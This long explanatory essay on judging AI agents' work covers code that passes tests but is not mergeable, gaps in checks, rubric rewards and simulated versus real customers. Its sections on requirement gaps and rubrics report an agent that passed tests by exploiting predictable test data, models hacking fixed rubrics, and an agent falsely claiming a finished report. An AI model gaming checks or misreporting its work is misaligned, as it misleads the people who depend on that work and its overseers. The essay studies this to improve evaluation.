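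Each attempt is also a "one-shot operation". A city can't easily undo a freeway it built as a test, because by then people have moved and businesses have closed. Court reminders could pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the city is pleased with its agent and closes the phone line where clerks answered questions. If attendance then falls, the city can reopen the line, but the clerks may have found other jobs, and residents arrested in the meantime can't recover the time they lost.

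People can often evaluate a policy even though its consequences have no definite end, as they do with medicines and bridges. They choose a period, measure what happens within it, and accept that they might miss something. No test can cover all of a policy's consequences, but a two-year test is often feasible, though expensive.

Disagreement about the goal is harder to resolve. Rittel and Webber wrote that a pluralistic society has "nothing like the undisputable public good". The court may want full attendance, while a public defender cares more about keeping clients out of jail. A reminder that brings frightened people to court could serve both goals, but excusing more absences might reduce both jailings and attendance. With better measurements, the two sides would know how large each change was, but they could still disagree about which change should count as success.

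The policy scholars John Alford and Brian Head argued in 2017 that too much of the literature presents wicked problems as so complex that nobody can solve them. In their view, problems are wicked to different degrees, depending on how complex they are and how much the people involved disagree. This seems right, and it makes the idea more useful for deciding what to test. Sending plain reminders is close to a tame problem, since the court does it thousands of times and most people agree on what attendance means. Finding out why people miss court is harder. The question of whether a city should jail people for missing a hearing on a minor charge has nearly all the properties on Rittel and Webber's list.

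Udo Pesch and Pieter Vermaas are less hopeful. In *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, they argue that the underlying dilemmas come from how present institutions work, so better administrative methods cannot resolve them. They want planners to treat public opposition as an opportunity to learn. If they are right, a better benchmark for policy advice would not resolve these dilemmas either, although it could still help with the tamer parts of the work.

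The city cannot, even in principle, return to an earlier point in its history and try a different decision. Evidence from other cities can partly make up for this, at a cost, if those cities are similar enough. Rittel and Webber doubted that they ever are, and called every wicked problem "essentially unique". That claim is too strong for court reminders, which work in much the same way in many courts, but it is more plausible for the reform of a whole court system.

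### Quality that the buyer cannot see or prove

Buyers sometimes can't judge work even when they can see its result. A shopper can judge the color of a coat before buying it and the taste of a soup after eating it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't evaluate in normal use without additional, costly information. Economists now call goods with such qualities credence goods. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the organ is diseased. The patient may recover equally well whether or not it was.

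In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, the economist Winand Emons gives more examples of services whose quality the customer can't infer from the result, good or bad. New brake shoes work just as well if the mechanic replaced the old ones too early. A wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last checkup may start to hurt, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist neglected it.

A city that pays for its court-reminder agent by the message could have trouble telling whether it is paying for unnecessary texts. Suppose the agent sends a resident seven texts and the resident comes to court. The attendance record would not show whether one text would have been enough.

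When the quality of work is hidden, someone can often check it with enough effort. A pathologist can examine the appendix, and a second mechanic can look at the old brake shoes if the garage has kept them. But the seven texts leave nothing comparable to inspect. Whether this resident needed the last six depends on what she would have done without them, which no one can observe, so the question can't be answered for her alone. The city could still compare average attendance between people who get one text and people who get seven.

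#### Observable but not verifiable

A buyer may see that the work is bad but be unable to prove it. Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party such as a court. Suppose the city and its supplier both know that the agent's messages have become confusing. The contract requires "clear communication", but neither side is sure how a judge would interpret that phrase or whether the judge would accept the evidence.

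The distinction is central to the work of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics. In *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory*, Klaus Schmidt gives two reasons why a contract may fail to enforce good behavior directly. One party may be unable to observe what the other does, or the parties may be unable to describe the relevant facts and verify them in court. Contracts then have to work indirectly, through financial incentives or the allocation of property and control. For instance, the city could keep the right to switch off the agent without having to prove anything.

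Researchers still disagree about how serious this obstacle is. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that parties who cannot describe future events in advance can often still write an optimal contract, provided they can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs. The result holds under assumptions that they found in most models of incomplete contracts at the time, though they gave examples where it fails.

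In the same literature, John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in the 1980s how a contract can use a fact that no court can check. Suppose the agent is worth either \$100,000 or \$60,000 a year to the city, and both the city and the supplier know which. The city announces a value and pays that amount. If it announces \$60,000, the supplier may challenge it. If the supplier does, the city pays a fine of \$30,000 and chooses whether to buy the service for \$80,000.

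- If the true value is \$100,000, the city will accept the offer, which exposes the false announcement, and the supplier receives the fine. The city has paid \$110,000 in total, so honesty would have been cheaper.
- If the true value is \$60,000, the city will refuse. The supplier then loses the sale and pays a fine of its own, so it has no reason to challenge an honest announcement.

The court only has to check what each side announced and paid. But the scheme requires both sides to know the value and to be confident that the other side knows it too, so it can help when both sides can observe quality that a court can't verify, but not when a city doesn't know whether the reminders work.

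#### Contracts for AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents start with the part of the work that a program can verify. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes a contract for each task, with a deadline and a condition that a program can check, such as whether a copy of a file has reached a second site. This catches a service that accepts the request and appears healthy but never copies the file. The check shows whether the agent met its obligation, but not why it failed.

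*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends the idea to larger jobs. Its rule of "contract-first decomposition" is to divide a job until the available methods can verify every part. For the court reminders, this would produce tasks such as finding the right date and delivering the message. A city that follows the rule strictly could delegate these tasks but not the goal of getting the resident to court, because her decision cannot be tested in a sandbox however finely the job is divided.

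Another proposal, from *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), is to add an "AI judge" to smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment automatically when their conditions are met. These programs cannot assess the quality of a complex piece of work, so the judge would read the work and the contract and return pass or fail. If the parties agree in advance to accept the verdict, it settles who gets paid even when it is wrong about the work, just as an umpire's call stands even when it is mistaken.

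## Tests, rubrics and expert grading of the work product

Most evaluations of AI work grade only the work product, mainly because measuring its effect costs too much. Executable checks are the strictest way to grade it. Rubrics and expert opinion are looser and can cover more of what people care about, but graders disagree more often, and a model in training has more grading mistakes to exploit.

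### Code that passes its tests

Software is the work best suited to executable checks, but even a program that passes its tests may not be ready to use. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared these two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests that the original programmers had written.

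The agent's solutions passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one solution for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could accept it as it stood. None of the 15 was good enough, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem found by the reviewers | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
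| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The solutions that passed had nearly as many problems outside the core function as those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. These estimates are rough, and four solutions is a very small sample. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

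A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

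The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had previously accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments.

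The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, but they come close to an institutional effect because maintainers decide what enters the project. The 68% is also a reason for caution about expert grading, since these experts rejected nearly a third of the work that their own projects had accepted. Some of those rejections may be due to the artificial setting, in which they couldn't run the usual automatic tests.

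Tests can also be too strict. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, report that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks before the release of SWE-bench Verified and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, and another good solution may look different. The screening also missed some tests that were too lenient, and a year later 26 of the 500 chosen tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

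### The requirement gap and the model gap

Better tests would fix some of these errors, but even a flawless test can check the wrong thing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the work of its UC Berkeley group, which includes the computer scientist Ion Stoica. The group asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved anything. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value when the test requested it.

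They describe software development as a loop in which an agent revises an implementation $P$ until

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}.$$

$E$ is the evaluator, such as a set of tests, $R$ is the written requirements, and $M$ is a model of the environment where the program will run, including the data it will receive. People want the program to satisfy their intent $I$ in the real world $W$. The requirement gap is the difference between $R$ and $I$, and the model gap is the difference between $M$ and $W$.

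The database had both a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that it must store whatever values users supply, and a model gap, because the test data were predictable, unlike users' data. Fixing either gap would have left the other in place.

Krentsel and colleagues separate these from the evaluation gap, where the evaluator accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions. A formal proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every case that $M$ allows, but it can't show that $R$ and $M$ were the right things to check. Lorica (2026) points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that mathematicians face the same problem with computer-checked proofs. The computer can establish that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant.

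The requirement gap is hard to close because people know more about what they want than they can write down, and because they find out what they want by seeing results. In one of the paper's examples, a manager doesn't realise that an agent needs human approval for large refunds until it has paid out its first four-figure one. A developer could train a model to imitate the manager's judgements, but even if it matches every past judgement, it may differ from the manager on a new case.

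The city's sandbox check has a requirement gap because a message that looks like a scam can pass it. It also has a model gap if the sandbox gives every resident a private phone while real residents share phones or change numbers. The city could add "raises attendance" to the requirements, but $M$ would then have to include how residents respond, so the city would again have to simulate people.

Krentsel and colleagues conclude that developers can narrow the two gaps but generally can't prove they have closed them, and recommend using evidence from real use to revise the requirements, the model and the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which proposes independent checks for software written by agents, similarly has people approve the requirements and uses evidence from the running system to correct the model. Both proposals rely on evidence that doesn't exist until the system is in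 use.

### Checks written by AI

Writing executable checks by hand is slow, so developers have begun to ask language models to write them. If this works well, developers could train AI systems on many more office tasks, at least on producing the work product.

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system that writes a program to grade later attempts at a task. It works from the task description and the starting files, without access to a correct solution or any attempt. The model that writes the program is also given a list of the evidence the program will be able to inspect, a searchable library of 19,603 professional rules that task descriptions often leave unstated, and nine short principles for writing checks. One principle is that an attempt that only claims success must fail.

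They measured how well the resulting programs agreed with each benchmark's official verdicts, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Veritas reached 0.79 on a benchmark of customer-service conversations, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on command-line tasks, ahead of all seven general-purpose systems that ran the same language model. If half of all verdicts were passes, a kappa of 0.79 would correspond to agreement in about 90% of cases and 0.47 to about 73%.

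When these programs were wrong, they usually rejected correct work. On the command-line tasks, Veritas's programs accepted only 45% of the official reference solutions. Rejecting correct work is safer than accepting bad work if the program decides what gets released, but in training it would penalize an agent for correct work. Most of the graded attempts were artificial, such as an empty answer or a correct one with a corrupted file, and real attempts may be harder to judge.

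A checking program that works once may also fail when the starting data change. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, test this with 48 tasks on four web services. In one task, an agent must assign a garden plot to someone named Rashida without changing the plot's status. A model wrote a checking program when the status was "Active". When the researchers changed the starting status to "Dormant", the program rejected an agent that correctly left it alone and accepted one that wrongly set it to "Active". Such failures were fairly rare. On changed starting data, programs written by two DeepSeek models averaged 93% and 90% accuracy, with correct and incorrect outcomes weighted equally.

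The programs were stricter and much faster than a language model that inspects each result afresh. In one comparison, the programs accepted 3.5% of failed results and 77.8% of correct ones, while the model accepted 31.7% and 98.6%. A wrong rejection can do further harm when an agent acts on it. In one case, the program rejected an agent's correct assignment of work to a team. The agent then moved two items to the wrong team, and the program accepted the result. Agents produced more correct results when they were simply asked to finish the job and preserve completed work than when the programs decided when to stop.

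#### The verdict "unknown"

Checking programs in AgentProofBench can return "unknown" as well as "pass" and "fail". "Unknown" would often be the accurate answer for work whose result depends on people, such as getting someone to court.

However, the scoring gives programs little reason to answer "unknown". The benchmark's main accuracy measure gives no credit for either "unknown" or a wrong answer, so a guess can never score lower than "unknown". Ning and colleagues do report separate counts of the two. The main score in *Veritas* also treats a missing verdict as a wrong one. This scoring is reasonable when the evidence needed for a verdict exists and the program has failed to use it, as on these benchmarks. For court attendance, the same scoring would favor programs that guess.

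Veritas handles single requirements better. If none of the listed evidence can show whether an attempt meets a requirement, it is instructed to declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test. A city using the same rule could get a report that the date and recipient were correct and that attendance was unchecked.

### How benchmarks of professional work choose their tasks

Some newer benchmarks try to cover ordinary professional work, including tasks that no simple program can grade. They still need something to grade, and this affects which tasks they include.

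OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task asks for a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a legal brief. Other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The benchmark covers only self-contained work on a computer and leaves out tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

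These exclusions make the comparisons fairer, because both versions start from the same files and a grader can judge them side by side. They also remove much of the work whose success depends on other people. For example, a nurse persuading a patient to take a medicine does so mostly by talking, and succeeds if the patient takes it. GDPval could include a leaflet about the medicine, but the grader would judge only the leaflet.

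Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from UC Berkeley, has longer tasks and stricter grading. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), it contains 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments would take a person hours to weeks and include preparing a legal filing, building a financial model and designing a part for manufacture. An agent gets credit only for a complete and correct product. In mid-2026 the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest tier, the systems averaged 2.6%.

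The assignments are realistic, but the grades don't cover what happens after the work is delivered. A flawless legal filing can lose in court because the other side has the better case. All-or-nothing grading also makes it harder to tell how useful a failed product would be. A financial model with one wrong cell that takes ten minutes to fix gets the same zero as an empty file.

A high score on either benchmark is good evidence that a system can produce professional documents of the kinds tested. It is much weaker evidence about jobs in which documents are a small part of the work, because the tasks selected leave out most of the other work in those jobs.

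### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a work product. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Either kind can provide a training signal for writing, advice and other work that has no answer key.

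Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use rubrics to train a model that answers questions about images. Their method turns a rubric into a reward in five steps:

1. Several language models draft criteria for a task. Each criterion gets a weight and a label, "essential" or "additional".
2. The model in training writes a group of answers to the same task.
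3. A grader scores every answer on every criterion. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a date, a language model finds the date in the text and a program compares it with the right one. Otherwise a language model gives 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. The scores are multiplied by their weights and added up. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of zero, however good the rest of it is.
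5. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and makes the better answers more likely.

In the last step, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table applies the method to four invented court reminders. The date has a weight of 0.4 and the address 0.3, and both are essential. Plain wording has a weight of 0.2, and saying where to get help has a weight of 0.1.

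| Reminder | Date | Address | Plain wording | Help | Weighted sum | Reward | Compared with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.46 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.66 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.20 |

Training would make reminders like C more common and reminders like B much rarer. That is probably an improvement, but the calculation doesn't include court attendance. Plain wording gets points because whoever wrote the rubric believes it helps. If naming the nearest bus stop would bring more people to court, training on this rubric would not reveal that.

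Yu and colleagues compared their method with training on verifiable rewards alone. Their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks with each of three sets of training data, from 76.4 to 77.7, 76.4 to 78.1 and 77.4 to 78.2. The gains are small, and most of these benchmarks have definite answers.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found a larger gain on short stories. A frozen copy of the original model compares the new model's stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A new criterion is added every 100 training steps and gets half the weight, while the older ones share the other half. Human readers preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

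For fiction, this comes fairly close to measuring the effect, because stories are largely meant to please readers. The method also raised the score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, by 14.6%. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the gain means that answers better match doctors' criteria, and it doesn't measure any effect on patients' health.

#### How models exploit rubrics

Motwani and colleagues changed the criteria during training because a fixed rubric stopped working. When they trained a model with a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The model had learned to get high scores from the judge without writing better stories. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

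Grading errors matter more in training than in testing. A judge that slightly overrates long answers adds a little noise to a one-time test, as Yu and colleagues note, but in training the same error rewards length, so the model will write longer answers.

An agent can also exploit a judge that trusts its reports. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to track someone's spending and update a savings report. The agent replies that it has finished, but the report lists the Amazon total as \$1,147 when the account data show \$1,832.48. A judge that reads only the reply would reward the agent, and training on that verdict would teach it to claim success.

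The verifier Sauron accepts a claim only after checking it against the saved files or the log of the agent's actions. On 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, it scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of unmet criteria a verifier finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A judge that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65. Sauron also caught 97% of deliberately inserted failures and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs.

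This is strong evidence that careful checking can stop agents from lying about what they did on a computer. Checking doesn't help with a claim such as "this message will bring her to court", because no file or log contains the evidence.

### Can experts judge effects by looking?

An expert could perhaps read the reminder and estimate how well it would work. A clerk with twenty years at the court has seen thousands of people show up or stay away, and might notice problems that no rubric covers.

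An experiment on gym attendance let researchers compare such estimates with measured effects. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (*Nature*, 2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes that encouraged exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists working in small teams designed the programmes. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful offered a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout.

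Milkman and colleagues also asked outside judges to forecast the results, but the judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. Scientists had designed all of the programmes, yet more than half had no clear effect.

The comparison was hard because all 54 programmes were serious attempts by specialists, so obviously bad ideas had already dropped out and the differences among the programmes were modest. Experts would surely do better at telling a clear reminder from one with the wrong date. But the result is a good reason to distrust an expert's ranking of several competent messages, and a city has to choose among such messages once its agent reliably gets the facts right.

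Expert judgement is more trustworthy when the expert makes the decision that matters. A maintainer who calls a patch unacceptable is describing what they would decide themselves. A judge can say fairly reliably whether a written excuse for a missed hearing would be accepted in their own court. But a clerk who grades a reminder has to predict what somebody else will do, often somebody whose life is very different. Experts who inspect the work can therefore tell a city more about some institutional effects than about effects on people.

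### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

In 2026 researchers disagreed about how far AI systems' improvements on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. If they carried over reliably, a city could choose the model with the best coding scores and expect better reminders, and measuring effects would be less urgent.

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, makes the optimistic case that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. In November 2025 its best model beat the researcher's choice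 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer one did so 64% of the time.

In both measurements, another copy of Claude was the judge. As Anthropic acknowledges, the person was also already known to have chosen badly in each of the 129 moments. These problems make the absolute numbers hard to interpret, but they matter less for the trend, unless newer models are also better at producing work that Claude likes.

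The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about what recent training has achieved. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord accepts that reinforcement learning brought "dramatic improvements in reasoning" and in agents' ability to do work such as software engineering. But Ord objects that AI companies have "downplayed the ending of the remarkable era of pre-training scaling". In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous variety of text, and scaling this up used to improve almost all of the model's abilities at once.

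The inefficiency in the essay's title comes from how little a model learns from a pass-or-fail reward. A model may write many thousands of words before it gets one verdict. If it passes with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In pre-training, by contrast, every word provides feedback. If developers have to spend so many attempts to teach so little, they will get the most from tasks with cheap, reliable checks, and one might expect progress to concentrate there. But a small amount of information can still be widely useful. A model that learns from coding tasks to check its own work may do the same when it writes a letter.

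Direct evidence of a growing gap is weak. In METR's study of maintainers, the models' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' ratings improved faster than the test scores. METR's data end with models from late 2025.

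A strict standard of acceptance can also hide progress. If a model's drafts go from needing a complete rewrite to needing ten minutes of editing, the share that someone would accept unchanged may stay at zero. METR partly accounted for this by also counting patches that were at least 80% of the way to acceptance, and found about the same difference in trend.

On this evidence, skills seem to carry over from checkable tasks to ones that are harder to specify, though it is unclear whether they improve as quickly there. But the "open-ended" tasks in this dispute are mostly technical. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find out why thousands of training jobs were crashing. Nobody could describe the answer in advance, but everyone could see when the crashes stopped. Neither Anthropic's figures nor METR's cover tasks like the city's, where the result is what a resident does weeks later.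 To find out whether a better coding model also writes reminders that bring more people to court, someone would have to send some residents its reminders and others a weaker coding model's, then count how many in each group come.

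## Simulated people compared with real people

Sending rival reminders to real residents takes weeks, so developers who want a quick answer use simulated users instead. Whether they can trust the result depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between results from simulation and results from real people. In 2026, three research groups published measurements of this gap. Each had run the same test with both language models and people.

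### How a simulated customer works

Two of the three groups used *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the software company Sierra in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop or airline. It contains 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. The customer gets an instruction the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

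The test runs in five steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes the customer's opening message.
2. The agent asks who the customer is and uses its tools to look up the order and the products in stock.
3. The simulated customer answers the agent's questions, using the facts in the instruction.
4. Once they have settled on an exchange, the agent calls a tool that records it in the database.
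5. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct end state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information that the customer was supposed to get.

The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{database}} \times r_{\text{information}},$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. An agent that exchanges the right thermostat but picks the wrong keyboard gets nothing.

Both language models vary their wording a little each time, so an agent can succeed once by luck. Yao and colleagues therefore also report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of $0.8^8$, or about 17%. This is a sensible measure for a shop, where many customers make the same request and all expect it to be handled correctly.

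Each task has one correct end state, however the conversation goes. The simulated customer affects what the agent finds out, but the agent succeeds only if the database ends in that state. A simulated resident in a test of court reminders would have a much harder role, because it would also have to decide whether to come to court. If simulated customers are unreliable even in a keyboard exchange, the city has good reason to doubt its simulated attendance figures.

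Simulated customers remain common. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark covering several kinds of service, also uses one language model as the customer and another as the assistant, so it runs without people.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults from an online panel in the United States play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. Participants read the instruction, chatted with the agent as that customer and then filled in a survey about it. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 in both cases.

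The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

The transcripts suggest that this is because simulated customers offer information early and adapt to the agent's mistakes, which makes its work easier. One participant returning an air purifier identified the customer only as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, took three. It answered the agent's first question in complete sentences, giving the name and postcode and explaining that it didn't remember the order number. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip it had asked about.

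#### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons in a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})}{6}.$$

The four $D$ scores compare features of the customers' messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

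$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

and each $D$ is an average over several features. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers over five levels of task difficulty. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average gap between the model's survey answers and people's.

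DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. The table sets its scores beside those for one group of participants compared with another.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| $D_2$ | How much detail customers give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| $D_3$ | Questions and expressions of doubt or certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
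| $D_4$ | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| $100(1-\text{ECE})$ | The agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| $100(1-\text{MAE})$ | Survey ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| USI | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The average can mislead a developer who cares about only one of the parts. Much of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style, which includes features such as how often customers use dashes that probably have little effect on whether they get a refund. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but with it as the simulated customer, the agent's success rates were as close to those with real people as the rates for different groups of people were to each other. It would therefore be a fairly good choice for estimating how often this agent succeeds, though a poor one for studying how customers talk.

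More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. The small GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. This may be because developers train these models to be helpful and articulate, unlike many real customers.

#### Can developers repair the simulator?

Jacy Anthis, who studies simulated research subjects, told Stanford University (2025) that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. The simplest way to improve a simulation is to ask the model for more realistic behavior. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, and tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and frustration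 did not increase. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or to sound human did no better, with indexes between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, probably because the models had trouble following the instructions and not because they were realistically difficult. A simulator can therefore overstate or understate how often an agent succeeds with people, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

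#### What the reward misses

The participants' survey answers can also be used to check τ-bench's automatic reward. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes. They rated efficiency, how human the agent seemed and overall quality nearly the same in both groups of conversations.

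These figures do not prove that the program was wrong 70.6% of the time. A customer may leave satisfied because the agent said it had ordered the right keyboard, when the order in the database is for a different one. Participants may also have forgotten part of the instruction, so the agent did everything they asked but missed the required end state. Some τ-bench tasks also contain errors. But some of the disagreement reflects limits of the reward. For example, when company policy forbids what the customer wants, an agent that politely refuses can get a 1, the same as one that solves the customer's problem.

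Replacing the program with a language model's opinion creates a different problem, because the model can be more generous than people. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, its average rating for how human the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall score by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

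All the participants in that experiment lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant completed four of 18 shop tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

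The choice of simulator affected the agent's score in a test run before any people took part. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched from the first simulator to the second between two tests could easily mistake this roughly 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

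The researchers ran each shop task five times with a simulated customer, then chose the 18 tasks by taking three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the chosen tasks therefore averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

That looks fairly close, but errors on easy and hard tasks partly cancel. Seshadri and colleagues measure them with a calibration error of the same form as the one in the User-Sim Index:

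$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded with none of the simulated customers but with 30.8% of the real ones. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it did so with only 39.0% of real ones. These gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points. If all six levels have equal weight, the two together add 8.6 points to the total error of 15.1.

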